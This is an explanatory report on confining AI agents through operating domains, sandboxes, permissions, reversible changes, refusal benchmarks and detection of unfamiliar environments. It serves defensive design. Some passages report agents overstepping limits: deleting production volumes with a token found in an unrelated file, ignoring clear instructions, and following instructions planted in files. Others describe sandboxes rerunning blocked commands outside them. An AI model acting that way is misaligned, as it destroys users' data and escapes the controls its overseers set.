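Companies often release language models without anything like an operational design domain (ODD). In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending ODDs to AI systems in general. Safety engineers define risk as a combination of a hazard's probability and severity, both of which depend on what a system is for and where people use it. Khlaaf therefore calls the risk of a general model "intractable" to evaluate without a stated operating domain, because the model has too many possible applications.

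She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose. She argues that a general model likewise needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The earlier database example supports her argument, since the same delete command is routine in staging and disastrous in production. Her argument applies less well to a model's abilities. Anthropic could measure how well its models hack without knowing who would use them, and such a test can show that a harm is possible, though not how likely it is.

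Khlaaf's operating domain has five categories. The last column applies them to an imaginary agent that files staff expense claims.

| Category | What it covers | Example for the expenses agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Finance |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people whose data the system processes | The accounts clerk and the staff who submit claims |
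| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise, such as its data, model or interface | A claim form that contains hidden instructions to the agent |
| Protected characteristics | Age, race, disability and similar traits | The agent rejects more claims for disability equipment |
| Assets | Data, money, equipment and other things of value | Employees' bank details |

Assessors go through the combinations of these categories and record the hazards they find. They grade each hazard on four levels of severity and five of frequency, then add safeguards and regrade it until no unacceptable risk remains. One of Khlaaf's sample entries is a skin-cancer classifier that may miss a cancer because its training data underrepresents some skin tones. She grades this hazard as critical and probable.

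The method is better for finding hazards than for measuring them. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of probabilities to other research, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Her categories help people think through possible harms in advance, whereas a car can check the conditions in J3016, such as its location or speed, while it is driving. An agent also needs conditions that can be checked while it operates, so that something can stop it when they no longer hold.

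### The operational layer

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's safeguards into three layers according to when the necessary information becomes available. The *user layer* compares the agent's plan with the user's request and the applicable rules before the agent has observed its surroundings. The *operational layer* then checks whether the agent may act in those surroundings, and the *functional layer* controls each action as the agent carries it out.

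In one example, a robot in a care home has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if they need it. The user layer rejects a plan that would take the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer detects that a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15 and blocks that visit. It allows the robot to use a dim corridor to Room 12, but only below a set speed. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into its path.

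In their notation, $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of all states of the world that the agent could reach, and the ODD is a certified part of it, $\mathcal{W}_{\mathrm{ODD}} \subseteq \mathcal{W}$. Designers describe the certified part along five dimensions:

- *Physical*: the layout of the place, its obstacles and how things move.
- *Perceptual*: which sensors are working and how much they can detect.
- *Contextual*: the time of day, who is present and which areas are closed.
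- *Governance*: who has authorised the agent and which policies apply where.
- *Social or normative*: privacy and restrictions on particular roles.

The first three follow existing standards for vehicles. Bensalem and colleagues added the other two because an institution can forbid something that an agent is physically able to do, such as using a hospital corridor during certain hours.

The operational layer forms an estimate of the current state, $\hat w$, and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether it lies within the ODD. It also sets limits on how freely the agent may work there, which Bensalem and colleagues call the autonomy envelope:

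$$\mathcal{E}(\hat w) = (L, \Pi, H)$$

$L$ is the level of autonomy, $\Pi$ is the set of permitted actions and tools, and $H$ is the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint, which for a software agent could be a number of steps. The envelope lets designers respond to doubtful conditions without stopping all work. If a backup is late, for example, an agent could keep reading files but lose permission to change them.

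The layer always gives the same verdict for the same estimate, which makes it easier to audit. But its verdict is based on the estimate rather than the actual state, so if the estimate labels a production server as a staging server, the layer will consistently approve actions it should block. Enforcing even a precise ODD therefore depends on recognising when the agent has left it.

### Combining the layers' probabilities

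Bensalem and colleagues use the chain rule of probability to combine the layers. If $p_U$ is the probability that the user layer does its job, $p_{O|U}$ the probability that the operational layer does its job when the user layer has, and $p_{F|OU}$ the probability that the functional layer does when both others have, then

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O|U} \times p_{F|OU}.$$

If each factor is 0.99, the product is $0.99^3 \approx 0.9703$. The second and third factors are conditional on what happened in the earlier layers, so the formula does not assume that the layers fail independently.

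Designers may know only how often each layer succeeds overall. Call these probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The chance that at least one layer fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, so

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge 1 - (1-p_1) - (1-p_2) - (1-p_3) = p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2.$$

With 0.99 for each layer, this lower bound is 0.97. The true value could be as high as 0.99 if all three layers fail on the same runs. If an agent is safe on 97% of runs, an office that gives it 1,000 tasks a year should expect about 30 unsafe runs.

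One weak layer can also keep the bound low even when the others are strong. For the care-home robot, Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a lower bound of 0.77. If sensor wear reduces the operational layer's probability from 0.90 to 0.75, the bound falls to 0.62. Raising the other two probabilities to 0.99 then brings it back only to 0.73.

Another of their formulas, obtained by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, gives an upper bound, not the tighter lower bound they claim. It exceeds the true value by the probability that all three layers fail at once. In their own example, the formula gives 0.830, while the exact value is 0.826. A designer who relied on it as a lower bound would overstate the agent's safety.

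### Whether anyone can estimate these probabilities

Bensalem and colleagues say that their formulas are a target for certification and are not yet ready to certify a real system. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical methods that assume independent observations do not apply directly. The uncertainties in the three estimates also combine into a larger one. If the same language model runs several layers, one fault may make them fail together. The simple lower bound is still valid in that case, but it is often too low to be useful. If the model is replaced, everything has to be measured again.

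Reliability is easier to establish by testing in a narrow domain. Testers can restore the environment before each run, which makes the runs roughly independent even though the steps within a run depend on each other. If they draw tasks at random from the agent's real work and see no failures in 299 runs, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 0.99. For the same confidence in a rate of at least 0.9999, they would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. In the invented storage-volume example, an irreversible deletion was worth the risk only if the agent's reliability was roughly 0.9999 or higher.

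Testers who can run the complete system can count its unsafe outcomes directly instead of multiplying separate figures for its layers. The separate figures still help to find which layer to repair, but measuring them requires knowing the true state of the environment in each run. Otherwise, testers cannot tell whether the operational layer's verdict was right.

Repeated runs cannot measure conditions that are missing from the sample. If Waymo had tested its confirmation procedure on thousands of ordinary days, it would have found very few delays. Estimates from such runs are therefore most useful for frequent mistakes that people can undo. For rare, irreversible mistakes, it is safer to prevent the agent from taking the action that causes them or to make that action reversible.

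### A sample operating domain for an office agent

The expenses agent could have the following operating domain. The company and its details are invented.

| Part | What the domain allows |
|---|---|
| Task | File staff expense claims and update the monthly summary |
| Operating system | Windows 11 Enterprise, version 25H2, on one virtual machine that only the agent uses |
| Applications | Word and Excel from Office LTSC 2024, version 2408, without macros or add-ins; no browser, email or command line |
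| Account | `expenses-agent`, without administrator rights; no other login, even if the agent finds one |
| Data | Word and Excel files in the folder `Claims 2026`, which does not synchronise with any other device; no payroll or personnel files |
| Permitted changes | Rename and move claims within the folder, add rows to the summary, and move unwanted files to a holding folder for 30 days; no permanent deletion, overwriting or changes to sharing |
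| Autonomy | No approval for renaming a single file or adding a row; approval for any operation on more than 10 files; a checkpoint every 30 steps |
| People and hours | Weekdays from 9 to 5, while the folder's owner can reply within 15 minutes; no more than five agents per owner |
| Stopping conditions | A version, account or folder address differs from this list; the last backup is more than 24 hours old; someone has changed a file since the agent read it; a command returns no clear result; the owner does not reply in time |
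| Fallback | Make no further changes, keep the log and tell the owner which condition failed |

An ordinary program can check most of these entries. For example, it can check whether a computer runs Windows 11, version 25H2, whereas the agent would have to decide for itself what counts as "a suitable office computer". These conditions are easier to check than those for driving, because a computer can report its software version exactly but a car has to estimate how heavily it is raining. Software outside the model would have to enforce the limits, because an agent may ignore a clear instruction, as the Replit agent did.

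The version numbers matter because an update can change what a familiar command does. The rule about synchronisation is needed because a synchronised folder looks like any other, but when an agent deletes a file there, the software may also delete colleagues' copies. The shared storage volume that looked like a staging volume posed a similar problem. The ban on other logins would have forbidden the PocketOS agent to use the token it found in an unrelated file. The limit of five agents per owner is based on what happened in San Francisco, because the fallback is useless if the owner has 50 stopped agents to deal with.

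The domain probably still has gaps. For example, another department's spreadsheet might read the summary every night and break when the agent adds a row. The table would not show this dependency, and the agent would cause the problem without exceeding its limits. The restrictions still make the damage smaller and easier to reverse, because the agent cannot overwrite existing rows and the company has a recent backup.

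### Agents whose tasks nobody can list

A company may want a general agent because it does not know in advance every task that will come up. A short list of tasks would exclude much of what makes the agent useful. The similar extreme case in driving is a Level 5 system, which has an unlimited operational design domain (ODD) according to ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*.

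However, the company can permit one task at first and extend the permission after testing, which fits Khlaaf's principle of assessing each use separately. Suppose the accounts office wants the expenses agent to email staff about missing receipts. The owner adds one mail program and one address list to the domain. The agent first writes to a test mailbox, then to real staff, with the owner approving every message to them. If this goes well, the owner can approve messages in batches and allow more steps between checkpoints. In the notation of Bensalem and colleagues, the owner starts with a small $L$, $\Pi$ and $H$ and enlarges them as evidence accumulates.

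New permissions can be dangerous in combination with old ones. An agent that is safe when it can only read expense claims or only send emails may, with both permissions, email someone's bank details to the wrong person. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, which is a lot to test at once. Adding a twenty-first tool creates only 20 new pairs, so testing is more manageable if the domain grows one tool at a time. Some dangers involve three or more tools, and pairwise tests would miss those.

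Doing more of the same work can also count as an extension. In its filing, Waymo argued that established operators should not have to submit a new 30-day attestation, a statement about their on-road experience, each time they expand or modify their ODD. SFMTA wants companies to update their emergency plans whenever their fleets or service areas grow. The power cut supports SFMTA's position, because a procedure that had worked on a smaller scale failed when hundreds of cars needed it at once. An office that goes from five agents to 500 should test its fallback again, even if each agent does what it did before.

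Granting permission task by task takes time, and people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them. Owners can reduce the number of requests by reusing a tested domain for similar tasks. Some work is hard to define in advance, such as finding out why an unfamiliar server has failed. For such work, the owner can let the agent read widely but change nothing, and have someone who knows the server carry out the repair. The agent will work more slowly and may see confidential data, but the changes it can make stay limited even when nobody can list its tasks.

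## Confining an agent to known platforms and software

An operating domain like the one for the expenses agent is only a description, so software has to enforce it. Somebody has to turn each line into a password, a list or a network setting that still works when the agent is wrong about its surroundings. Military researchers worked on this problem before language-model agents existed, because they wanted agents that would deliberately destroy things.

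### Proposals for cyber-defence agents

An autonomous cyber-defence agent looks for hostile software on a computer network and removes it without waiting for a person. It may have to delete files or cut connections on a system damaged in ways its designers never saw, so a mistaken belief can lead it to destroy what it is defending. Tyugu (2012), in *Command and control of cyber weapons*, listed misunderstanding a situation among the dangers of such agents. He thought such misunderstandings were hard to avoid because the agent works among many operating systems and protocols, and its designers may not know them all. He considered it an obvious precaution to let the agent operate only on known platforms. He also thought it practically impossible to prove mathematically that an intelligent agent is safe, so he relied on strict constraints and careful testing.

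*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a 2017 NATO workshop in Prague, compares two ways of preventing an agent from causing harm. Designers can limit what the agent can do (*restriction*), or the agent can follow an ethical code and judge its own actions (*self-guidance*). The report treats restriction as the first design decision. Self-guidance depends on the agent perceiving its situation correctly. An agent that strictly follows the Geneva Convention may still attack people if the sensors that identify humans fail.

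Kott, Thomas and colleagues assess an agent's risk from its *impact*, the harm it can do, and its *reach*, how far that harm can extend. Their rule is that an agent's reach must not exceed what its task requires. In the earlier database job, the agent needs to delete some rows from one staging database. An administrator's password would extend its reach to every database in the company, adding risk without helping with the task.

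The report also warns that an agent on a computer with no network connection may still affect other systems, though people tend to assume it cannot. The Stuxnet worm was designed for one specific target but spread to other systems. The report advises similar caution about software boundaries. It also concedes that a restricted agent may be unable to do the job that justified building it.

The same NATO research group later designed such an agent. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, state that destructive actions "are allowed only on the computer where the agent resides". The agent may copy itself to another computer only under exceptional and specified conditions, and only within a friendly network. The designers accept that the agent may still break the computer it is defending, and they weigh this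 risk against what the enemy might do if the agent held back.

Applied to today's agents, a rule about location would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the volume was on the hosting company's machines. The user whose agent deleted the home directory would still have lost it, because it was on the agent's own computer. The rule would also prevent an office agent from changing anything in an online service, where much office work now happens.

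In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) keeps the rule about location but does not limit the agent to known platforms or software, so Tyugu's suggestion from a decade earlier is more explicit. Kott compares the agent to a robot that has to carry a chain saw, and accepts that nobody can eliminate the risk. He doubts that a human supervisor stepping in during an attack would help any more than a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears. He argues that people should instead set the agent's goals and constraints beforehand and adjust them at leisure. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) also discuss constraints in the agent's algorithms as a way to build trust in it.

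Kott argues against live supervision because an attack can be over in seconds. An agent that clears out old records isn't under that time pressure, and waiting an hour for approval does little harm. His case for setting constraints in advance also applies to this agent.

Another proposal is to give each agent fewer tasks. Training environments for cyber-defence agents often let a single agent detect intruders, block them and restore damaged machines. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) recommends limiting an agent to one of these stages, or to one function within a stage, because an agent with fewer possible actions is easier to build, test and deploy. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe current systems as having some ability to respond by themselves, within constraints that people set beforehand.

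### One request under six restrictions

Suppose an engineer at the online shop asks an agent to delete the test orders from the staging database. Designers can restrict the agent in six common ways, each of which catches a different mistake.

An *allowlist* names the programs and sites that the agent may use, and separate software blocks everything else. Here it might contain one database program and the shop's internal documentation. The agent then couldn't open the hosting company's control panel, even if it decided that deleting the whole storage volume there was the quickest way to remove the test orders. The list keeps the agent away from tools that nobody has examined, but the designers must still know what the permitted tools can do. That is hard with a database program that can delete either one row or every table. Lists of sites are even less precise, because a list that permits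 GitHub normally permits every project on it, including those of strangers.

*Fixed software versions* keep a tested command from changing what it does. If version 4 of the shop's cleanup script deletes test orders, and version 5 also deletes the customer accounts attached to them, an agent that knows the command from version 4 will predict the wrong result in version 5. Fixing the version prevents this error for software on the shop's own machines. But an online service can change without the customer installing anything, as Railway did when it began to delay deletion commands sent by programs. That change made agents safer, but customers could not have blocked one that made them less safe.

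With *separate credentials*, the agent has only the staging password, so a false assumption about the environment leads to a refused login, as in the earlier database job. This works only if the agent cannot find another password. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, so designers also need to search everything the agent can read for stray credentials. Separate passwords don't protect production if both environments keep their data on the same volume.

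*Narrow permissions* limit the damage from an agent's mistakes in the database it is meant to use. Many database systems can let an account delete rows from one table without letting it remove the table, and some can limit the account to rows with a certain label. An agent that misreads "test orders" as "orders" can then delete only the rows labelled as tests. This protection depends on the labels being correct. If an employee once placed a real order from a test account and it was labelled as a test, the agent will delete that order too.

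*Network isolation* means that the agent's machine can connect only to the staging server. It provides some of the same protection as separate credentials, but it still works if the agent has found a valid production password. It works only if the isolation is real, and in Anthropic's hacking tests it was not, though neither company involved knew this. A simple precaution is to run a small program before each run that tries to reach an outside address from the agent's machine and prevents the agent from starting if anything replies.

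Finally, designers can make changes *reversible*. The database could hide deleted orders for a week before removing them permanently. This is the only one of the six measures that covers mistakes nobody predicted, such as a misunderstanding about which test orders the engineer still needed. It works only if somebody notices the mistake within the week and the undo command can reverse every effect of the deletion. If the shop's software sends a cancellation email whenever an order disappears, restoring the order will not recall the email.

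These restrictions don't require the agent to be right about its environment, but each relies on the designers being right about something. A single false belief can also defeat several of them at once. For example, an engineer who wrongly believes that a server is a staging server may give the agent its password, open the network route to it and grant permission to delete from its tables. Only reversibility then remains as a protection. In this case, having a second person confirm which server is which would help more than adding a seventh restriction.

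### What coding agents offer by default

The built-in protections of commercial agents vary a good deal. Zhong and colleagues, whose collection of 290 reports supplied the earlier figures on damaged files, also compared the safeguards in six coding agents. The middle columns of the table give the default rules for each product's own file tools, and the last column covers commands the agent runs on the command line.

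| Product | Changes inside the project | Files outside the project | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses changes | On, but offers to rerun blocked commands outside it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but offers to rerun blocked commands outside it |
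| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | Optional |

Only two of the six products turn on a sandbox by default, and both offer to run a command outside the sandbox if it interferes with the command. A user who switches products may therefore lose this protection without noticing.

The sandboxes also caused problems in 41 of the 290 reports, either by blocking something legitimate, such as a project's own tests, or by failing to protect files that the agent could reach inside them. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to leave the sandbox push people to turn it off. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request didn't help because it showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

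### A filesystem that holds changes for review

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS to address these problems. It sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary files and controls access to them no matter which command the agent uses. It has three main protections.

The first is *staging*. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate store and leaves the original alone, but the agent sees its files as though the change had happened. At the end, the user sees a list of everything the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted, and accepts or rejects the changes. The agent cannot accept them itself.

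YoloFS also takes a *snapshot* after every command and shows the agent what that command changed. If a command to reformat code has deleted two documents, the agent can see this at once and restore the previous state. Seeing a list of effects instead of a bare success message helps the agent avoid an error discussed earlier, wrongly believing that an action succeeded.

Neither protection helps if the agent reads a password, because nobody can undo a read. YoloFS therefore lets the user set *permissions* on files and folders. The user can allow access, forbid it, allow reading only, or choose to be asked each time. If the user chooses to be asked, the agent's command pauses for an answer, and YoloFS refuses access if none comes. The user can turn an answer into a lasting rule, so they don't need to write a complete policy before the work starts.

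To test the first two protections, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a command to package some software also deleted its source code. They gave the tasks to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks, and in the other it examined the program first and asked the user. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks without being told to look for it.

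In the other 3 tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project's source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this for a normal part of deployment. Another overwrote two settings files, and the agent thought the new contents were what an installation would produce. Each time, the agent perceived the change correctly but misunderstood what it meant, which is a failure at the second of Endsley's levels. The original files survived because YoloFS was still holding the changes for review.

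Zhong and colleagues count all 11 tasks as successes for YoloFS. For those last 3, this assumes that the user reads the list and objects. The test used a program that gave fixed answers to the agents' requests instead of real users, so it does not show how many people would have clicked "accept". The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code each. Two missing files are much easier to spot in a project that small than among several hundred expected changes.

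YoloFS's protections did not hinder simple work. On 112 routine tasks, such as copying a file or searching a folder, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Codex did about as well as Claude Code with YoloFS, with a 100% success rate and 0.4 interruptions per task. Gemini CLI completed only 75% of the tasks, mostly because its own rules kept it from accessing files outside the project.

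YoloFS covers files on the agent's computer. A deletion command sent to a hosting company over the network changes no local file, so YoloFS could not have delayed the command at PocketOS. At most, it could have kept the agent from reading the token, if Crane had set a rule for the file containing it. For remote services, the company running the service has to provide the delay, as Railway now does.

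### How reliably models refuse by themselves

A company could skip much of this and tell the model what it is for. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models follow such an instruction. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for a bank, one for medical appointments and one for personnel questions. The instructions stated each assistant's role, what it should and should not answer, and what to say when it refused.

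Every assistant received 50 questions that belonged to its purpose and 3,351 that did not. The second group were factual multiple-choice questions from a standard test of general knowledge. The researchers then had another model reword these to look like part of the assistant's job while still asking the same thing. They tested 20 models whose weights are public and 6 commercial ones, and combined the results in a score. If $A$ is the percentage of proper questions that the model accepts, and $R$ is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions, the score is

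$$\text{OS} = \frac{2AR}{A + R}.$$

This average, the harmonic mean, is low if either number is low. A model that refuses everything or accepts everything scores zero.

| Model | Accepts proper questions | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
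| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

In these English results, the best models of 2025 were good at refusing off-topic questions, and later ones may be better, but performance varied in ways a buyer could not predict. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused plain off-topic questions about equally often, yet GPT-5 answered more than a third of the disguised ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly all of the plain questions but refused most of the disguised ones, perhaps because the rewording made them look suspicious.

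Answering one off-topic question also made the models more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues let the personnel assistant answer one disguised question, then tested it again in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain off-topic questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. Mistral still refused almost every plain question, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%.

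Reminders helped some models but made others less useful. Lei and colleagues added a line after each question telling the model to concentrate on its original instructions. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of proper ones. With the same line, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94% of disguised questions, up from 37%, but its acceptance of proper questions fell from 97% to 57%.

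Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control of its boundaries, and that this may point to worse failures. That is plausible, but they did not test it, since their models only answered questions and had no tools. A model might answer a stray algebra question because it sees no harm in it and still decline to delete a database. The replays of the UK incident suggest that models also sometimes describe a harm correctly and then carry on.

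Claude Opus 4.1 let through about one disguised question in 21, whereas a database rejects every deletion from an account without permission to delete, however someone words the request and whatever happened earlier in the conversation. But software limits like this can't separate a question about parental leave from one about chemistry, because the model answers both with the same ability to write text. They suit boundaries between resources, such as servers, folders and accounts. Where the boundary depends on what a request means, designers have to rely on a model's judgement, either the agent's own or that of a second model that checks its work, and should expect some errors.

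### What governments recommend

Official guidance has begun to list these restrictions, mostly as advice. Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance recommending technical and other measures to organisations that deploy agents. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

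The recommended measures match several of the six restrictions. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* lists *least privilege* (giving an agent only the access its task requires), development in sandboxed environments, and human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds limits on an agent's write access to databases, allowlists of trusted servers, and sandboxes for any code the agent runs. The framework also advises organisations to consider how they present approval requests, which is relevant to the 31 reports where the request gave the user too little information.

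Cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have published similar advice. According to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company, they recommend deploying agents gradually, strictly separating privileges and planning for rapid rollback. The agencies also tell organisations to assume that agents will do unintended things until evaluation methods improve.

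The NATO workshop's rule that an agent should reach only what it needs is the principle of least privilege. By that standard, the default settings of the six coding agents look permissive. Cursor's file tools can change files outside the project without the user's approval, which few programming tasks require. A company that follows the Singapore framework would have to tighten such settings itself, because the framework is addressed to organisations that deploy agents and the products do not meet it by default.

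### What confinement costs

The most obvious drawback of confining an agent is that it prevents the agent from doing some work. Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 of their 290 reports partly to fixed rules that did not suit the task. Some rules were loose enough to allow damage, and others were so strict that people removed them. One Cursor user switched off the protection against deletion so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user needed only a temporary exception for one folder, but the protection could only be switched on or off for everything. Rules that a user can change for one folder, as in YoloFS, reduce this problem but give the user more decisions to make.

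Fixed software versions need upkeep. Suppose an agent uses 12 programs, and testing a new version of each takes two hours. Updating them all every month takes 24 hours a month. Updating every three months averages 8 hours a month, but the agent may then run for up to three months on software with security flaws that the makers have already fixed and publicly described. A sensible compromise is to install urgent security fixes at once, with a short test, and leave new features for the quarterly update. Even so, the restriction takes staff time for as long as the agent is in use, and if staff stop doing this work, it fails without any obvious sign.

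An allowlist restricts which programs an agent can use but does little to control the data those programs handle. An agent may open an unfamiliar spreadsheet in a spreadsheet program it knows well. In 21 of the 290 reports, the model followed instructions that an attacker had placed in a file, a web page or a similar source. A permitted programming tool can also run code written by strangers, because most software projects include outside components. Narrow permissions and network isolation matter more here than the allowlist, since they limit what the agent can do after it has read something misleading. For example, an agent without internet access cannot follow a document's instruction to send a password over the internet.

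A boundary that was set up correctly can still fail later. An engineer might open a network route to track down a fault and forget to close it, or a new colleague might receive a copy of the agent's account with a few extra permissions. The written operating domain stays the same, so anyone who consults it will believe that the agent is still confined. Testing the boundary from inside before each run, by trying a few actions that ought to fail, catches such changes better than an annual review of the settings. These actions must be harmless if they succeed, so the test should try to read a dummy file or delete a dummy record. The agent must also be unable to edit the test program, for the same reason that YoloFS does not let an agent change its own permissions.

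## Recognising an unexpected environment before acting

Testing the agent's boundary before each run can reveal an open network route or an extra permission, but it won't reveal that a colleague has renamed a folder since yesterday or that the agent's notes about a server are out of date. The agent or the software around it has to detect such mismatches during the work, before the agent makes its next change.

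### From observation to fallback

Suppose the expenses agent is about to add this week's claims to the monthly summary. A program compares the computer with the operating domain and finds that Excel is one version newer than the version listed in the domain, and that the last backup is 30 hours old when the limit is 24. Under the sample domain, either difference stops the agent. Designers who want fewer interruptions can have the program first judge whether a difference would change what the agent should do.

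The new version and the old backup don't matter for reading claims, but they could matter for adding rows. The new version might handle the sheet differently, and the company might be unable to restore yesterday's work. The agent can check how the new version behaves by adding a row to a scratch copy of the summary, which is worthwhile when the chance of a loss times its size outweighs the effort of checking. Testing doesn't fix the old backup, so the agent should only read claims until the backup has run. If the rows are due today, it can ask the owner, and if the owner doesn't reply, it should stop.

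Software can detect that its environment is not what was expected by checking facts directly, measuring how much an input differs from the training data, or predicting an action's result and comparing it with what happens.

### Checking the facts an action depends on

Every command assumes something about its environment, such as that a file exists. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, write $\phi(a)$ for the conditions that action $a$ assumes and $s$ for the current state. The false assumptions are then

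$$H(a, s) = \{\,p \in \phi(a) : p \text{ is false in } s\,\},$$

and the action is faulty if this set contains anything. In 4,398 runs of a coding agent, they found 9,595 faulty commands, spread over 44% of the runs. Most involved missing files and folders (43%) or Python packages and names (42%). When the agent recovered, it typically needed three more steps.

The detector reads a proposed command and any Python script the command would run, lists the conditions it can identify, and tests each one without changing anything. On 2,508 human-labelled commands, 94% of its warnings were correct, and its overall score implies that it caught about 72% of the faulty commands. A check took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with almost 18 seconds for the best AI judge. In 79 live tasks, the warnings cut running time by 15.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved.

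When the detector cannot tell whether a condition holds, it allows the command to run. This is sensible if a package is missing, because the command will fail with an error message and the agent can try again, but it would be a bad rule for deleting a database.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies errors that produce no error message, which are the more dangerous kind. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but somebody adds a line near the top before the edit goes through. The edit overwrites the wrong lines, and the software reports success. In tests on real Python files, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files after a shift of one line. Edits that quoted the exact text they were replacing never went to the wrong place, because the software refused any edit whose quoted text it could not find.

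An action can specify the environment it is meant for. The PocketOS deletion command identified a volume only by its number. If the command had also required the environment's name, and Railway had checked that name against its own records, Railway could have refused a deletion based on a mistaken belief about staging.

For the database job, the facts to check are the account, the host and the software version. Many database systems return all three in reply to one harmless query, and a program can compare them with the operating domain just before each write. Only 4 of the 9,595 faulty commands involved a wrong version, but Shan and colleagues looked for commands that had produced errors, and a command that behaves differently in a new version may not produce one.

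The check should not depend on the agent remembering to run it. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes a rule, enforced outside the model, that blocked every write until the agent had completed a required verification. With the rule, none of 467 writes went through before verification, compared with 4.3% for the same agent without it, and the agent completed about as many tasks.

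Some checks also raise false alarms. Althoubi tested a checker on 9,930 shell commands, about a fifth of which were valid. Checking only the grammar and whether the program existed caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one. Also checking each command's options caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but flagged 10% of the valid ones, because the help pages it relied on were incomplete. His solution is to block a command only when it fails an exact check, and to warn when it fails a less certain one.

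### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Direct checks need somebody to list the facts to check. Statistical detectors are designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs without such a list, a task researchers call *out-of-distribution detection*. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, applied the idea to agents that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen. They first tried existing detectors, each set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Even the best also accepted 32–49% of unfamiliar ones.

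Their own method turns each training example, a screenshot with an instruction, into a list of numbers taken from inside the model. It calculates the average of these lists and each example's distance from that average. The distances form clusters, and a new input counts as unfamiliar if its distance is too far from the centre of every cluster. Its accuracy was between 89.5% and 100% on eight datasets, but with one other underlying model it fell to 33% on smartphone data. The tests measured how well the method separated one dataset from another, which is probably easier than separating a staging screen from a production screen in the same program.

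An unusual input is often harmless. A new colour scheme can change every pixel on a screen without affecting what the buttons do, and Wu and colleagues observed that examples farther from the average tended to have higher success rates. Inputs that look familiar can also be dangerous. For example, the production database may have the same tables, menus and colours as staging and differ only in a few characters of its address.

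Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why better statistics may not solve this. A model trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate them. Shown an airplane, it may confidently call it a cat or a dog, because its training didn't reward learning what an airplane looks like. In one experiment, they trained a model on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a common detector could use it to flag dogs as unfamiliar. The detector scored 0.537, barely better than guessing. A model can also be uncertain about a familiar kind of input, such as a blurred photograph of a cat.

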